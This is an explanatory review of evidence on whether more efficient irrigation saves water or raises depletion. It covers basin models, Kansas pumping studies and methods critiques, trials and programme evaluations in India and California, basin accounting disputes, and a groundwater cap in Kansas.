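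Farms can also irrigate more land. Cunha-e-Sá and Roseta-Palma cite the area around Portugal's Alqueva dam. In 2017 the agriculture minister announced that cutting the average application there from 5,000 to 3,000 cubic metres a hectare would allow the irrigated area to grow from 120,000 to as much as 167,000 hectares. Total application would fall by 17%, from 600 million to 501 million cubic metres. If each hectare of crop consumed as much as before, total crop consumption would rise by 39%. Whether depletion also rose would depend on how much of the original 5,000 cubic metres a hectare had been returning to usable water. The authorities also lowered the price of water by 20% to 33%, which would further encourage consumption.

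Water rights often permit all of this. Chicago Policy Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Subsidized Irrigation Conservation* (2015) distinguishes a right to apply a certain amount of water from a right to deplete an aquifer by that amount. It argues that unless the right is clearly defined, farmers tend to use the water they save to raise yields or grow crops that need more water. Suppose a farm has a right to withdraw 100 units but uses only 80, because at an efficiency of 0.6 the last 20 are not worth the cost of pumping. With r = 0.875, it depletes the basin by 52 units. After an upgrade to 0.9, the last 20 units may become worth pumping. If the farm then withdraws the full 100 units, as its right allows, depletion rises to 91.25 units, an increase of 75%.

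### Drip subsidies on the Upper Rio Grande

*Water conservation in irrigation can increase water use* (Ward and Pulido-Velazquez, 2008) is the best-known calculation of these effects for a real basin, the Upper Rio Grande, which flows from Colorado through New Mexico to Texas. According to ENN's *"Efficient" Irrigation Tool May Deplete More Water*, Ward became interested after engineers, farm consultants and water officials reported that farms with drip irrigation were using a larger share of the region's groundwater, although Ward at first dismissed their concerns.

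Ward and Pulido-Velazquez used a computer model to compare the effects of different subsidies for drip irrigation. The model links the basin's hydrology to crop growth, farm economics and the laws that divide the river, and it tracks water from the stream to the field and then into the air or back to the ground. At the highest subsidy, farmers in the irrigation district applied 40,000 acre-feet less water a year, but the district ran a deficit of 36,700 acre-feet because return flow shrank and higher-yielding crops consumed more. Ward and Pulido-Velazquez concluded that programmes to reduce diversions or applications cannot guarantee any saving, and that real savings require accounts that track depletion and rewards for reducing it.

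Brinegar and Ward's later model of the same basin shows the mechanism in more detail. It covers 2006 to 2025 and finds the allocation of water among four farming districts, two cities and recreation on six reservoirs that maximises their combined economic benefit. The allocation must comply with the treaty with Mexico and the compact between the three states, and must leave a minimum flow for an endangered fish. Every aquifer and reservoir must also end the period at least as full as it began.

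The subsidy applies only in the Elephant Butte Irrigation District in southern New Mexico. A drip system there costs $2,500 an acre, or $364 a year over ten years with interest. Brinegar and Ward ran the model 11 times, raising the subsidy from 0% to 100% of that cost in steps of 10 percentage points. The annual averages with no subsidy and with a full subsidy are as follows.

| Elephant Butte Irrigation District | No subsidy | Full subsidy |
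|---|---|---|
| Land under drip (acres) | 19,800 | 66,100 |
| All irrigated land (acres) | 85,700 | 89,300 |
| Water applied (acre-feet) | 376,200 | 296,500 |
| Crop consumption (acre-feet) | 190,700 | 217,000 |
| Consumption as a share of water applied | 51% | 73% |
| Farm income | $46.8 million | $60.6 million |

Water applied fell by 21%, while crop consumption rose by 14%. Irrigated land grew by only 4%, so most of the increase came from higher consumption per acre, which rose by 9%. Alfalfa accounts for more than half of the extra consumption. Under flood irrigation, the district applied 134,000 acre-feet to alfalfa, and the crop consumed 57,600. Once the subsidy reached 60% and all the alfalfa was under drip, the district applied 72,000 acre-feet, and the crop consumed all of it.

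The district's efficiency rose by 44% and its consumption by 14%, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.35 in the formula. At that elasticity, withdrawal falls and depletion can rise. The figure is not a measured price elasticity, because it combines the effects of the subsidy, higher yields and changes in land use.

Much of the result also depends on Brinegar and Ward's inputs. They assume that crops consume practically all the water applied by drip irrigation and about half of the water applied by flood irrigation. They took the yields and costs of drip from their interviews with growers. The model then calculates how many acres would switch to drip at each subsidy level. It is therefore stronger evidence about which farms would adopt drip than about how much more water an acre of alfalfa consumes under drip. However, satellite estimates of evapotranspiration described in *Sample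 records for drip irrigation system* also indicate that drip fields in the area consumed more water than flood-irrigated fields of the same crop.

Consumption rises in the model because the subsidy lowers what farmers pay for drip irrigation below its real cost. Competition between farmers for a shared river is not the cause, since the model allocates water for the benefit of the whole basin. Reservoir evaporation rises even more than crop consumption, from 381,000 to 430,000 acre-feet a year. Brinegar and Ward attribute this to the extra water that reservoirs hold to supply the fields' higher consumption, which exposes a larger surface to a hot, dry climate.

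More depletion does not always make the overall outcome worse. Brinegar and Ward calculate that total economic benefits in the basin rise from $669 million to $684 million a year, and they conclude that the gain in farm income exceeds the losses. But they do not subtract the subsidy from this total. At $364 an acre on 66,100 acres, a full subsidy would cost taxpayers about $24 million a year, more than the $15 million gain. They also leave out most of the environmental value of water in the river.

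Other specialists disputed how far the 2008 result extends. Mahbub Alam, an irrigation specialist at Kansas State University, told ENN that it was "an absurd proposition", objecting that return flow carries farm chemicals and cannot have the same value as clean water left in the stream. If a unit of return flow is worth only half a unit of river water, the effective r in the worked example falls from 0.875 to about 0.44. With crop consumption unchanged, the upgrade would then save the equivalent of 18.75 units instead of 4.2, and the elasticity needed to cancel the saving from a small gain in efficiency would rise from 0.19 to 0.68. Efficient irrigation is therefore much more attractive where return flow is salty or polluted, though the paradox remains possible.

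Charles Burt, who chaired an irrigation training centre at California Polytechnic State University, thought the effect of drip irrigation varied by region. In Kansas and Texas, where drip would often replace centre pivots that lose water to evaporation, he thought total evapotranspiration could fall, depending on how farmers designed and managed the sprinklers. For California, he agreed with Ward and Pulido-Velazquez that drip raises consumption. The disagreement is largely about r and which losses the new equipment removes.

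Dagnino and Ward (2012), in *Economics of Agricultural Water Conservation*, later modelled a sub-basin of the Rio Grande and again found that subsidies reduce the water farmers apply but can increase the water crops deplete. The three studies share an author, a region and a general approach, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

### A peak in water use

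In the Rio Grande model, consumption keeps rising as the subsidy grows. In *Modeling Irrigation Efficiency Paradox From Farmers' Behaviors*, however, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that total water use in the Hedong Irrigation District in Ningxia, China, first rises with efficiency and then falls.

They derived a formula for the elasticity of total water use with respect to efficiency, which gives the conditions for a paradox. They also built an agent-based model, which simulates many farmers making their own irrigation decisions, and joined it to a physical model of water and crop growth. The combined model can therefore track changes in both land use and water use as efficiency improves.

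With a limit on farmland, total water use peaked at 932 million cubic metres a year, at an efficiency of 0.60. Without the limit, it peaked at 953 million, at an efficiency of 0.80. The middle half of the simulated results ran from 926 to 940 million with the limit and from 948 to 983 million without it, so the ranges do not overlap. The limit lowered the peak by only about 2%, but it meant that water use began to fall at a much lower efficiency.

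A single fixed elasticity cannot produce a peak like this. The response has to be strong at first and weaken later, as one would expect when crops approach full watering and farmers run out of land to add. In an earlier presentation of the work, *Understanding the paradox of irrigation efficiency from the perspective of water pricing*, Hu, Wang and Zhao (2023) traced the paradox to the same two conditions: efficiency has not risen far enough, and cultivated land can expand freely. On this account, a district that raised its efficiency only to 0.60 would have paid for upgrades that brought its water use to its highest level.

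Higher efficiency reduced water use on rice but increased it on wheat and maize. A district's response therefore depends on its mix of crops, and an average elasticity from one place could have the wrong sign in another.

Depletion may still be rising after total water use has peaked. If total water use means withdrawal, then withdrawal is level at the peak while efficiency is still improving. Crop consumption is withdrawal multiplied by efficiency, so it must still be rising at that point, and so must depletion if any of the unconsumed water is recoverable. Depletion would therefore peak at an efficiency above 0.60, if it peaks at all. A basin manager who relied on withdrawal figures could conclude that depletion was falling while the aquifer was still losing water faster each year.

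In the simulations, water use also peaked at a higher efficiency in wetter conditions and at a lower one in drier conditions. A district at an efficiency of 0.60 could therefore be past the peak in a run of dry years but short of it in a run of wet ones. Hu and colleagues propose adjusting the costs of water, crops and land as efficiency changes.

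## What happened to water use when real farms converted?

The Rio Grande and Ningxia results came from models, which rely on many assumptions about how farms and crops respond. Records from working farms can test those assumptions, but they are hard to interpret because farmers choose whether to convert. Those who buy better equipment may have been planning to expand anyway, or may care more than their neighbours about saving water. Nobody can observe how much they would have pumped if they had not converted.

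Much of this debate among economists is about western Kansas, where the state keeps unusually complete pumping records. Farms there draw on the High Plains Aquifer, also called the Ogallala, which refills very slowly. Farmers first replaced flood irrigation with centre pivots. From the mid-1990s, most conversions were from standard pivots to ones with dropped nozzles, which hang just above the crop. Researchers often call the newer system LEPA, for low energy precision application.

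### Twenty thousand wells

Pfeiffer and Lin, in *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?* (2010), used records of the amount pumped, the equipment and the crops for about 20,000 wells a year between 1996 and 2005. The average well supplied 129 acre-feet a year. Public programmes paid up to 75% of the cost of new equipment, in the hope of slowing the aquifer's decline.

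Engineers would expect dropped nozzles to save little water. Pfeiffer and Lin assume that flood irrigation is about 70% efficient, standard pivots 85% and dropped nozzles 90%. Lowering the nozzles should then cut pumping by 5.6%, or about 7 acre-feet at the average well, if the crop consumes as much as before. A slight shift towards crops that need more water, or a slight error in the statistics, could cancel that saving.

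With crops and acreage held constant, wells feeding standard pivots pumped 15.4 acre-feet less than wells feeding flood systems. Wells feeding the more efficient pivots, which have dropped nozzles, pumped only 11 acre-feet less. Pivot owners also planted about 26 more acres of corn than flood irrigators did, and a few more acres of alfalfa, soybeans and wheat. Once Pfeiffer and Lin included those choices, both kinds of pivot were associated with more pumping than flood irrigation. The extra corn acreage was almost the same for both kinds, which suggests that farmers changed crops when they bought a pivot, not when they lowered its nozzles.

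This kind of comparison cannot establish causation, because a farmer who wants to grow corn may buy a pivot for that purpose. Pfeiffer and Lin therefore used the subsidy money allocated to each county as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects pumping only by affecting who converts. If the subsidies meet that condition, and counties with more money both converted more and pumped more, then the equipment must have caused the increase.

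On that basis, a 1% increase in the share of acres under dropped nozzles raised pumping per farmed acre by 1.7%, compared with the same increase in standard pivots. Pfeiffer and Lin described this as a rebound of more than 100%. Dropped nozzles also led farmers to plant more corn and soybeans in this analysis, though not in the comparison between wells.

The instrument is questionable because officials may have sent more money to counties where farmers already wanted to irrigate more. Pfeiffer and Lin adjust for each county's farmed area and for changes in the depth of its water table, but they acknowledge that they cannot verify that the instrument is valid. The sums were also small, averaging $6,634 per county a year.

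The size of the effect is doubtful too. Pfeiffer and Lin estimated that an average county pumped about 8,800 acre-feet more when about 3,300 more acres had dropped nozzles. But an average county pumped 68,828 acre-feet, and 1.7% of that is about 1,170. An extra 8,800 acre-feet over 3,300 acres is also 2.7 acre-feet an acre, three times the total an average irrigated acre received. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size. In the journal version, Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014) still mainly concluded that conversion had increased pumping, and they attributed the increase only "in part" to changes in crops.

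Li (2019) reached a similar result for the same aquifer in *Environmental Policies and Institutions in Food-Energy-Water Nexus*, in a chapter written with Jinhua Zhao. Pumping rose moderately after farmers adopted LEPA. About half the rebound came from irrigating more land and growing crops that need more water, and the other half from watering more heavily.

Li also found that the rebound was generally larger on farms with larger water rights. A Kansas right sets a maximum for each year, and many farmers stay well below it. Cameron-Harp's *Does Flexibility Save Water?* reports averages of 376 acre-feet authorised and 167 pumped for 2001 to 2021. A farm with those figures can more than double its pumping without exceeding its right. A farm already at its limit cannot legally withdraw more, though its depletion could still rise.

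### A method that can reverse the sign

By 2014 the paradox seemed well established in Kansas. The challenge came from a general statistical problem with two-way fixed effects, a method economists have commonly used to measure the effect of a change that people adopt at different times. The method accounts for each farm's usual level of pumping and for each year's weather and prices, which it assumes affect all farms alike. It then attributes the remaining differences to the equipment.

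The method can give badly wrong estimates when farms convert at different times and the effect of conversion changes over time. For example, two farms might each pump 100 units every year without new equipment. One converts before year 2 and the other before year 3. Conversion saves 5 units in the first year and 20 in the second, as the farmer learns to use the system.

| Pumping (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
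|---|---|---|---|
| Early farm | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Late farm | 100 | 100 | 95 |

With two farms and three years, the two-way estimate is the average of two comparisons:

- From year 1 to year 2, the early farm's pumping falls by 5 and the late farm's does not change. The estimated effect of conversion is −5, which is correct.
- From year 2 to year 3, the late farm converts and its pumping falls by 5. The early farm now serves as the comparison, although it has already converted, and its pumping falls by 15. The estimated effect is −5 − (−15) = +10.

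The average is +2.5, which implies that conversion increased pumping, even though it reduced pumping on both farms in every year, by an average of 10 units. The error arises because the method uses the early farm's trend as the normal trend while that farm's savings are still growing, so the late farm's pumping appears to rise by comparison. If conversion saved a constant 5 units, the early farm would pump 95 in year 3, both comparisons would give −5, and the estimate would be right.

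Mendez's *Difference-in-Differences for Regional Data* explains one remedy, which is to estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year and then average the effects. Farms that have already converted never serve as the comparison. In the example, that leaves only the first comparison and an estimate of −5. Measuring the 20-unit saving would require a third farm, still unconverted in year 3.

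Cameron-Harp and Hendricks (2025), in *Efficiency and Water Use*, applied such a method to both Kansas conversions. They showed that staggered adoption and changing effects make the two-way method give the wrong sign for withdrawals. With the appropriate method, they found no significant evidence of the Jevons paradox.

*Water Resource Management and Irrigation in Kansas* (Cameron-Harp, 2025) reports different corrected results for the two conversions. Moving from flood irrigation to centre pivots improved efficiency by more than 20% and immediately reduced withdrawals. Farmers irrigated about as much land as before but applied less water to each acre. Moving to LEPA improved efficiency much less, and its effects in the first years were small and statistically insignificant. Some evidence suggested that, over the longer term, LEPA helped farmers adapt how heavily they watered.

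This undermines some earlier findings more than others. The 2010 paper estimated pumping with ordinary regressions and with the subsidy instrument, so the two-way bias does not by itself explain its result. That paper's weak points are its instrument and its arithmetic. The bias also does not usually reverse a finding. *What To Do (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (2023) describes a reanalysis of 37 political science articles, where corrected estimates tended to agree broadly with the originals but were less certain. Older irrigation studies therefore need to be rechecked one at a time.

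### What survives in Kansas

The claim that dropped nozzles made Kansas farms pump more is now doubtful. But none of these studies found a clear saving from the nozzles in the years after conversion, even though the subsidies were meant to save water. An expected saving of 5.6% may be too small to detect among thousands of farms that also changed their crops and acreage.

The case that centre pivots save water is stronger, but it is about withdrawals. At the efficiencies Pfeiffer and Lin assume, a farm that switches from flood to pivot can withdraw 17.6% less and still supply its crops with the same amount of water. If it cut withdrawals by less than that, its crops would be consuming more. Flood irrigation also sends more water below the roots than pivots do. Some of that water may eventually return to the aquifer, though it could take years because the water table is 125 feet down at the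 average well. A fall in pumping at conversion could therefore overstate the gain to the aquifer.

The distinction between pumping and depletion matters less for dropped nozzles because, as in Nebraska, they mainly cut evaporation. Pumping records are therefore a fair guide to depletion, and the lack of a detectable fall in pumping suggests that the nozzles did little to slow the aquifer's decline.

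Cameron-Harp reports that pivots allowed farmers to keep irrigating for longer. In an aquifer with almost no recharge, a farm that pumps less each year but continues for ten more years may take as much water in total. The aquifer would then stay usable for longer, which could be well worth having for a farming town, but little more water would be left in it at the end.

State averages cannot settle the dispute. According to a review that Cameron-Harp quotes, Kansas farmers applied 24% less water per acre in 2018 than in 1998, mostly because they had switched from furrows to sprinklers. But in much of western Kansas, wells are now limited by the thinning aquifer rather than by water rights, so some farms would have pumped less whatever equipment they owned.

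Cameron-Harp's view departs less from the 2014 paper than the 2025 paper might suggest. In *Does Flexibility Save Water?*, a later talk to Kansas farmers, Cameron-Harp still cites the 2014 paper as evidence that efficient equipment can raise extraction, and argues that subsidising equipment does not conserve water unless something also limits total extraction.

### Free pumping in India

Fishman, Giné and Jacoby (2023) ran a randomised trial of drip irrigation subsidies in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh and followed the farmers for three years. Because the subsidies were offered at random, any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the offer, not from which farmers chose to convert. Farmers in the subsidised group pumped as much water as the others, but they earned higher profits and passed more water to adjacent plots.

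Pumping an extra litre cost these farmers nothing, so drip irrigation gave them no financial reason to run their pumps for less time. They could use water saved on one plot to irrigate another. Because they withdrew as much water as before and more of it reached crops, depletion probably rose, as in the earlier worked example. The trial measured pumping, not consumption, so it supports that conclusion only indirectly. It also does not show how drip would affect water use where water or electricity is expensive.

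In *Climate Maladaptation and the Commons*, Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz (2025) studied a much larger Indian programme, with a budget of $1.35 billion, covering 227 subdistricts in seven states. The programme began in March 2020 and mainly adds to existing subsidies for drip and other micro-irrigation. On average, it had no detectable effect on groundwater extraction.

That average combined two opposite results. Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz divided subdistricts by how widely farmers share their groundwater. Where water moves easily sideways through the rock, one farmer's pumping lowers the water table under many others, so they measured sharing by this ease of flow, weighted by the number of farming households nearby. The programme cut extraction by 9.2% in the half of subdistricts with less sharing and raised it by 11.0% in the half with more. The evidence for the increase is stronger. If the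 programme had no effect, the probability of an increase that large occurring by chance would be less than 1%, while the probability for the decrease is between 1% and 10%.

Their explanation depends on who benefits when a farmer saves water. Efficient irrigation makes water more valuable both this year and in future years. A farmer with a nearly private supply can respond by saving water for later, because most of it will still be there. A farmer who shares the supply with a hundred others keeps only about a hundredth of any water saved, and so has good reason to use more now. In their model, θ is the share of the future cost of pumping that a farmer ignores. Above a certain value of θ, better technology widens the gap between what farmers pump and what would be best for them jointly.

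The price mechanism works in the same direction regardless of who owns the water, but here the same subsidy has opposite effects depending on how many people share the aquifer. The controllers described earlier assign no value to next year's water table, so in that respect each is equivalent to a farmer with θ = 1, even when its farm is the only one using the aquifer.

Changes in land use fit the explanation. Farmers did not sow more land in either group of subdistricts, but where they shared groundwater widely, the share of land growing more than one crop a year rose by 2.4 percentage points, a fifth above its earlier level. It did not rise elsewhere. Where there was less sharing, farmers in the programme used groundwater as a reserve, pumping less in normal years and more in dry ones. Those in areas with more sharing pumped more in normal years and less in dry ones, apparently because they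 had already drawn the water table down.

The results match the theory, but they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Areas where water flows easily and many households farm may also differ from other areas in soil, crops, markets or access to power, and any of these differences could also affect how farmers respond to a subsidy.

### Consumption seen from above

Both Indian studies look at extraction, but Picciotto (2025), in *A Clean SWEEP?*, estimates consumption, the quantity that matters most to a basin. The study covers SWEEP, a California programme that subsidises drip lines, moisture sensors, efficient pumps and other equipment. Picciotto takes satellite estimates of evapotranspiration from each field and subtracts the part that rain supplied.

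SWEEP cannot fund every eligible applicant, so Picciotto compares farms that received a grant with similar farms that applied in the same year and region but were turned down. Both groups wanted the equipment, which removes one large source of bias. Picciotto recounts that an earlier evaluation, Wallander and Hand (2011), found signs that a federal subsidy programme increased irrigated area and water use, but the effect became insignificant once the evaluation allowed for which farmers chose to take part.

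The grants had no significant effect on average water consumption. The estimated change over the whole period was 0.002 acre-feet an acre, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.082 to 0.085. Farms with grants had been consuming 2.35 acre-feet an acre, so an average change of more than about 4% in either direction is unlikely. The applicants had predicted savings of 1.07 acre-feet an acre, or 46% of what their crops consumed. Part of the gap between predicted and estimated savings may reflect return flow, the applied water that drains back to streams or aquifers. Reducing it lowers the amount pumped but not the consumption estimated from satellite data.

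As in India, results varied around the average. Projects that installed drip lines or micro-sprinklers reduced consumption by up to 0.18 acre-feet per acre (about 8%), while projects without them increased it by up to 0.14 acre-feet per acre (about 6%). Farms with access to river or canal water switched to crops that need more water, but their measured consumption did not rise.

Water use fell on farms with drip, contrary to the Rio Grande model and Charles Burt's expectation for California. One possible reason is that many California farms already watered their crops fully, so drip mainly reduced evaporation from wet soil. Picciotto's data cannot confirm this, because a satellite estimate combines evaporation from the soil with water that passes through the plant.

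Picciotto points out that some farms that did not get a grant may have bought the equipment with their own money, which weakens the comparison. If most of the farms without grants did so, the two groups would look alike even if the equipment had a large effect. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of the grants than about the effect of the equipment.

There is evidence of rebound outside Kansas. *The rebound effect on water extraction from subsidising irrigation infrastructure in Australia* used 2,481 surveys of farms in the Murray-Darling Basin and found a rebound in extraction among irrigators who had received subsidies. This result also concerns the water farmers extract, not the water they consume.

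### Counting cases and weighing them

The widest tally of the literature, by Pérez-Blanco and colleagues, covers 230 case studies of more efficient irrigation.

| Effect on the water available elsewhere | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Less water | 70.4% |
| More water (a real saving) | 11.2% |
| No significant change | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous | 5.9% |

The 70% in the top line is not the chance that the next project will backfire, because researchers do not choose their cases at random. They tend to study places where water is scarce and where someone already suspects that a subsidy has failed, and a paradox is easier to publish than a null result. The tally also counts models alongside measurements, and the assumptions in some models, such as Brinegar and Ward's, partly determine the result. Several models of one basin by overlapping teams would each add to the count but provide little independent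 evidence.

The tally also predates the 2025 critique, so it may include estimates that would change or lose significance under the newer methods. Even so, savings appear in only about one case in nine. If efficient irrigation routinely left more water for others, that share would probably be higher, because governments and equipment makers have strong reasons to publicise such cases.

Among the individual studies, the Andhra Pradesh trial gives the best evidence of cause and effect because assignment was random. The corrected Kansas estimates come next. They use many years of pumping records and compare converting farms with farms that had not yet converted, although the farmers chose when to convert. I would be less confident in Picciotto's comparison of applicants, and less confident again in the Indian programme study, which compares whole subdistricts. Pfeiffer and Lin's early estimates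 rank lower still because they depend heavily on the subsidy instrument. Simulations are the weakest evidence of what happened, though they remain the best way to trace water through a whole basin.

If the question is whether the basin lost water, the order changes and Picciotto's study ranks first, because it is the only one of these that measures consumption directly. The Andhra Pradesh trial and the Kansas studies measure pumping, so inferring depletion from their results requires an assumption about return flow. No study listed here combines random assignment with a measurement of depletion.

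The better studies suggest that more efficient equipment often saves less water than its promoters predict and sometimes increases extraction, particularly where pumping is free or many farms share the supply. It can also cut withdrawals substantially, as pivots did in Kansas. A rebound above 100% is possible but depends on local conditions, so these studies don't support the paradox in its strong form.

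### Sensors and software

The evidence so far concerns pipes, nozzles and subsidies. There is much less evidence on software that schedules irrigation, and most of it comes from programmes that paid for several things at once.

The largest sample comes from SWEEP. Three quarters of the 1,294 projects in Picciotto's analysis included soil moisture sensors, often with weather stations or flow meters. The finding that average consumption did not change therefore applies largely to farms that planned to install sensors. But because the average project combined four or five types of technology, the finding does not isolate the sensors' effect.

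Splitting the projects by equipment does not isolate the effect of automated control either. Consumption rose in projects without drip lines or micro-sprinklers, but these used a mix of sensors, pumps, solar panels, meters and other devices. Farmers may have watered their crops more fully because scheduling improved or because energy became cheaper. Picciotto found no difference between projects with and without pump improvements, which slightly weakens the energy explanation.

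Only 65 of the funded projects included automated valves or irrigation controls, the fewest of any of Picciotto's 14 categories, and Picciotto did not estimate their effect separately. These projects probably varied widely, since the category would include both a valve on a timer and a program that plans irrigation from a forecast.

Cameron-Harp summarises field results from two Nebraska projects that gave farmers soil probes, weather stations and telemetry for monitoring pivots remotely. One covered 1,300 acres in the west of the state from 2014 to 2017. The other ran in central Nebraska from 2018 to 2021, with 50 producers and 10 control fields. Using soil probes saved 3 to 4 inches of water (about 75 to 100 mm) in the west and 1 to 1.5 inches (25 to 38 mm) in the centre.

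Those savings are large for a device that does not change how water reaches the crop. As with any improvement in scheduling, how much they helped the aquifer depends on how much the farmers had been overwatering.

The savings also depended on farmers continuing to use the probes. Once the subsidy ended, 95% of farmers kept the telemetry because it was convenient, but only 10% to 15% kept the probes and weather stations. Most found them more trouble than they were worth. An automatic controller might sustain the savings better, since it reads the probes itself and the farmer does not have to act on them every few days. But it could also increase water use by removing the inconvenience that sometimes stops a farmer from irrigating.

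Forecasts of the savings from better irrigation scheduling are easier to find than measurements. Picciotto cites a California model by Christian-Smith, Cooley and Gleick (2012), which predicted that better scheduling could cut agricultural water use by about 10%, compared with 3.5% for switching from flooding to more efficient systems. If that is right, scheduling software could save more water than new irrigation equipment. But the 10% is a modeled estimate, and SWEEP applicants' calculations also showed large savings. The claim that AI-run irrigation will cause a rebound is also a forecast, extrapolated from evidence on drip lines and nozzles.

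The field trials of controllers in Puglia and elsewhere compared plots over a season or two, so they could not detect farmers adding a second crop, irrigating another field or passing water to a neighbour, the responses that cancelled savings in India. Detecting these would require farms that switched to automated valve control on known dates, similar farms that did not, and several years of records on both pumping and evapotranspiration. Kansas already collects pumping records for about 13,000 groups of water rights, and evapotranspiration can already be estimated field by field from satellite data. Researchers still need a large enough group of automated farms to follow.

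## When does efficient irrigation leave more water for others?

Efficient irrigation left more water for others in about one in nine of the 230 cases that Pérez-Blanco and colleagues reviewed. Whether a project can do so depends on where the unused water went before the upgrade and whether anything stops the farmer from consuming the water saved.

### Water that nobody could use

An upgrade leaves more water for others when it stops a loss that benefited no one. Lowering sprinklers out of the wind and cutting drainage to the sea or to a salty aquifer both do this. In the earlier example, the basin gained only 4.2 of the 33.3 units that the farm stopped withdrawing. If the same farm drained to the sea, the basin would gain all 33.3.

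Critics of efficiency programmes accept that some water savings are real. In *Does Improved Irrigation Technology Save Water?*, a review for the FAO, Perry and Steduto (2017) say savings are real where the return flow runs to the sea or into saline groundwater. They also single out tree crops, where drip irrigation cut water consumption by an average of about 6% compared with flooding, while production rose. This is probably because drip irrigation wets less of the bare ground between the trees.

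Return flow can also arrive too late or too dirty to be much use. Seepage that reaches a river in December doesn't help a farmer who needed it in July. The best evidence here on water quality comes from Spain, which upgraded 1.79 million hectares of irrigated land between 2002 and 2015. *Effects of the irrigation modernization in Spain 2002-2015* (Berbel, Expósito and colleagues, 2019) reports that upgraded areas in the Júcar basin used 27% less fertiliser, and that nitrogen pollution from farmland across the basin fell by about 10%. In the Ebro basin, upgrades reduced both the volume of return flow and the nitrates and salts it carried.

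Whether an upgrade saves water also depends on how fully the farm watered its crops before. Berbel, Gutiérrez-Martín and Expósito, in *Impacts of irrigation efficiency improvement on water use, water consumption*, modelled a crop like maize in a Mediterranean climate. In their model, a farm with plenty of cheap water withdraws 35% less when it switches from furrows to drip, but its crop consumes about as much as before because it was already getting all the water it could use. If the farm can obtain only 70% of what its crop needs, the same upgrade reduces withdrawal but raises consumption, and return flow falls by nearly a quarter. A real saving is therefore most likely on a farm that already waters its crops fully and whose excess water drains to where it is of no use.

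### The dispute over basin accounting

The Pacific Institute, a water research group in California, has made a broader case for efficiency. In *Water-use Efficiency and Productivity*, Gleick, Christian-Smith and Cooley (2011) criticise what they call the basin approach, which holds that efficiency can save very little in a dry place like California because somebody downstream already makes good use of most of the water a farm loses.

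Critics see three flaws in the basin approach. In their view, it underestimates how much water evaporates without helping a crop, and how far better technology and management could reduce that loss. It counts only "new" water as a gain, so it ignores the value of producing more from the same supply. It also leaves out benefits such as cleaner water, a more reliable supply, lower energy use, and fewer dams and canals to build. However, Gleick grants in *Transcending Old Thinking About California Agricultural Water Use* that the approach helped clarify questions of scale.

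Perry and Steduto accept much of the last point, agreeing that modern systems save fertiliser, reduce pollution, often need less labour and give farmers a wider choice of crops, but they disagree about water. They asked more than 150 specialists for evidence of how modern irrigation affects water consumption and received few careful measurements. Most of those were inconclusive or showed that consumption had risen.

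They distinguish the harvest per unit of water delivered, which is easy to raise, from the harvest per unit consumed, which hardly changes for grain, fibre, forage and sugar cane in a given climate. Farmers can earn more from each unit of water by growing more valuable crops, but that leaves no more water for anyone else.

A programme might clean up a river and raise farm incomes while leaving less water in the basin, so both sides could be right about the same project. They disagree on a narrower factual question, which is how much useless evaporation there is to cut. The amount varies by place, so a promoter who claims a saving for the basin ought to have measured it there.

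### Who receives the saved water?

Even when an irrigation upgrade really saves water, the saved water must be allocated to someone. In *The iGains4Gains model guides irrigation water conservation and allocation*, Lankford, Amdar and colleagues (2025) treat conservation as a way of allocating water among the irrigation system that makes the saving, neighbouring irrigators, society and nature. Their spreadsheet model divides irrigated land into three zones. The primary zone is upgraded, and its owner can use the water it no longer loses to irrigate an expansion zone. The reuse zone, which usually belongs to a neighbour, depends on the return flow.

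The neighbour may lose water whether or not the owner expands, while cities and rivers gain only if the owner does not expand and the water rules allocate the saved water to them. Using hypothetical scenarios for the Amman–Zarqa basin in Jordan, Lankford and colleagues found it difficult to simultaneously reduce total consumption, maintain crop production, lower carbon emissions and leave more water for nature. They built the scenarios to demonstrate the model, not to forecast outcomes there.

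A more detailed model of the Yakima basin in Washington State shows that upgrading to efficient irrigation helps some users and harms others. Malek's *Are Efficient Irrigation Technologies a Winning Solution in the Yakima River Basin?* compares three scenarios, in which no farmers upgrade, all farmers upgrade, or farmers upgrade only if it is profitable. The simulations cover the historical climate and ten possible future climates.

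Efficient systems reduced diversions from the river but raised consumption, leaving less water available in the basin as a whole. They also reduced return flow, which makes up about 40% of the Yakima's summer supply. The river ran higher in spring and lower in summer. Farm revenue rose and farms used less energy but employed fewer people, while hydropower and fishing were worse off.

An annual total would hide these seasonal effects, since extra water in May doesn't help fish in August. *Irrigation efficiency and water conservation* (Ruffing and Freed, 2026) therefore proposes tracing how a project changes the pattern of a river's flow as well as farm water use. Malek warns against applying the Yakima results to other basins, because they depend on local reservoirs and water rights. The model also keeps those rights as they are, so it doesn't show whether different rules could have protected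 those who lost out.

### A cap in Kansas

A 2012 Kansas law lets groundwater districts write their own pumping limits, which the state's chief engineer approves and enforces. Farmers in Sheridan 6, an area of 255 square kilometres above the High Plains Aquifer, were the first to use it. Since 2013 they have been allowed 55 inches of water per eligible acre over each five-year period, about 20% less than they used before. A farm's eligible land is the most it irrigated in any year from 2007 to 2010, so watering an extra field does not increase its allocation. Wells must have meters, and the maximum fine is $1,000 a day.

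*The Impacts of a Local Enhanced Management Area on Groundwater Use* (Lambert, Golden and colleagues, 2025) compared wells in Sheridan 6 with wells up to three miles outside it.

| Five-year pumping by the wells studied (acre-feet) | Sheridan 6 | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the cap | 126,200 | 120,231 |
| 2013–2017 | 85,361 | 113,924 |
| 2018–2022 | 88,674 | 110,593 |

The raw fall of 32% overstates the cap's effect, because the years before the cap included a severe drought. After adjusting for rainfall, crops and fixed differences between wells, Lambert and colleagues estimate that the cap cut pumping by 24% in the first period and 12% in the second, relative to the neighbours. They found no sign that the two groups were diverging before 2013. All the wells came under the cap on the same date, so the estimate avoids the staggered-adoption problem that affected the earlier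 Kansas studies.

Pumping in Sheridan 6 rose by only 4% between the two periods, so the smaller second figure does not mean that farmers went back to their old habits. The neighbours had adopted a looser cap of their own in 2018, and Sheridan 6 farmers could by then carry over up to 5 unused inches per acre.

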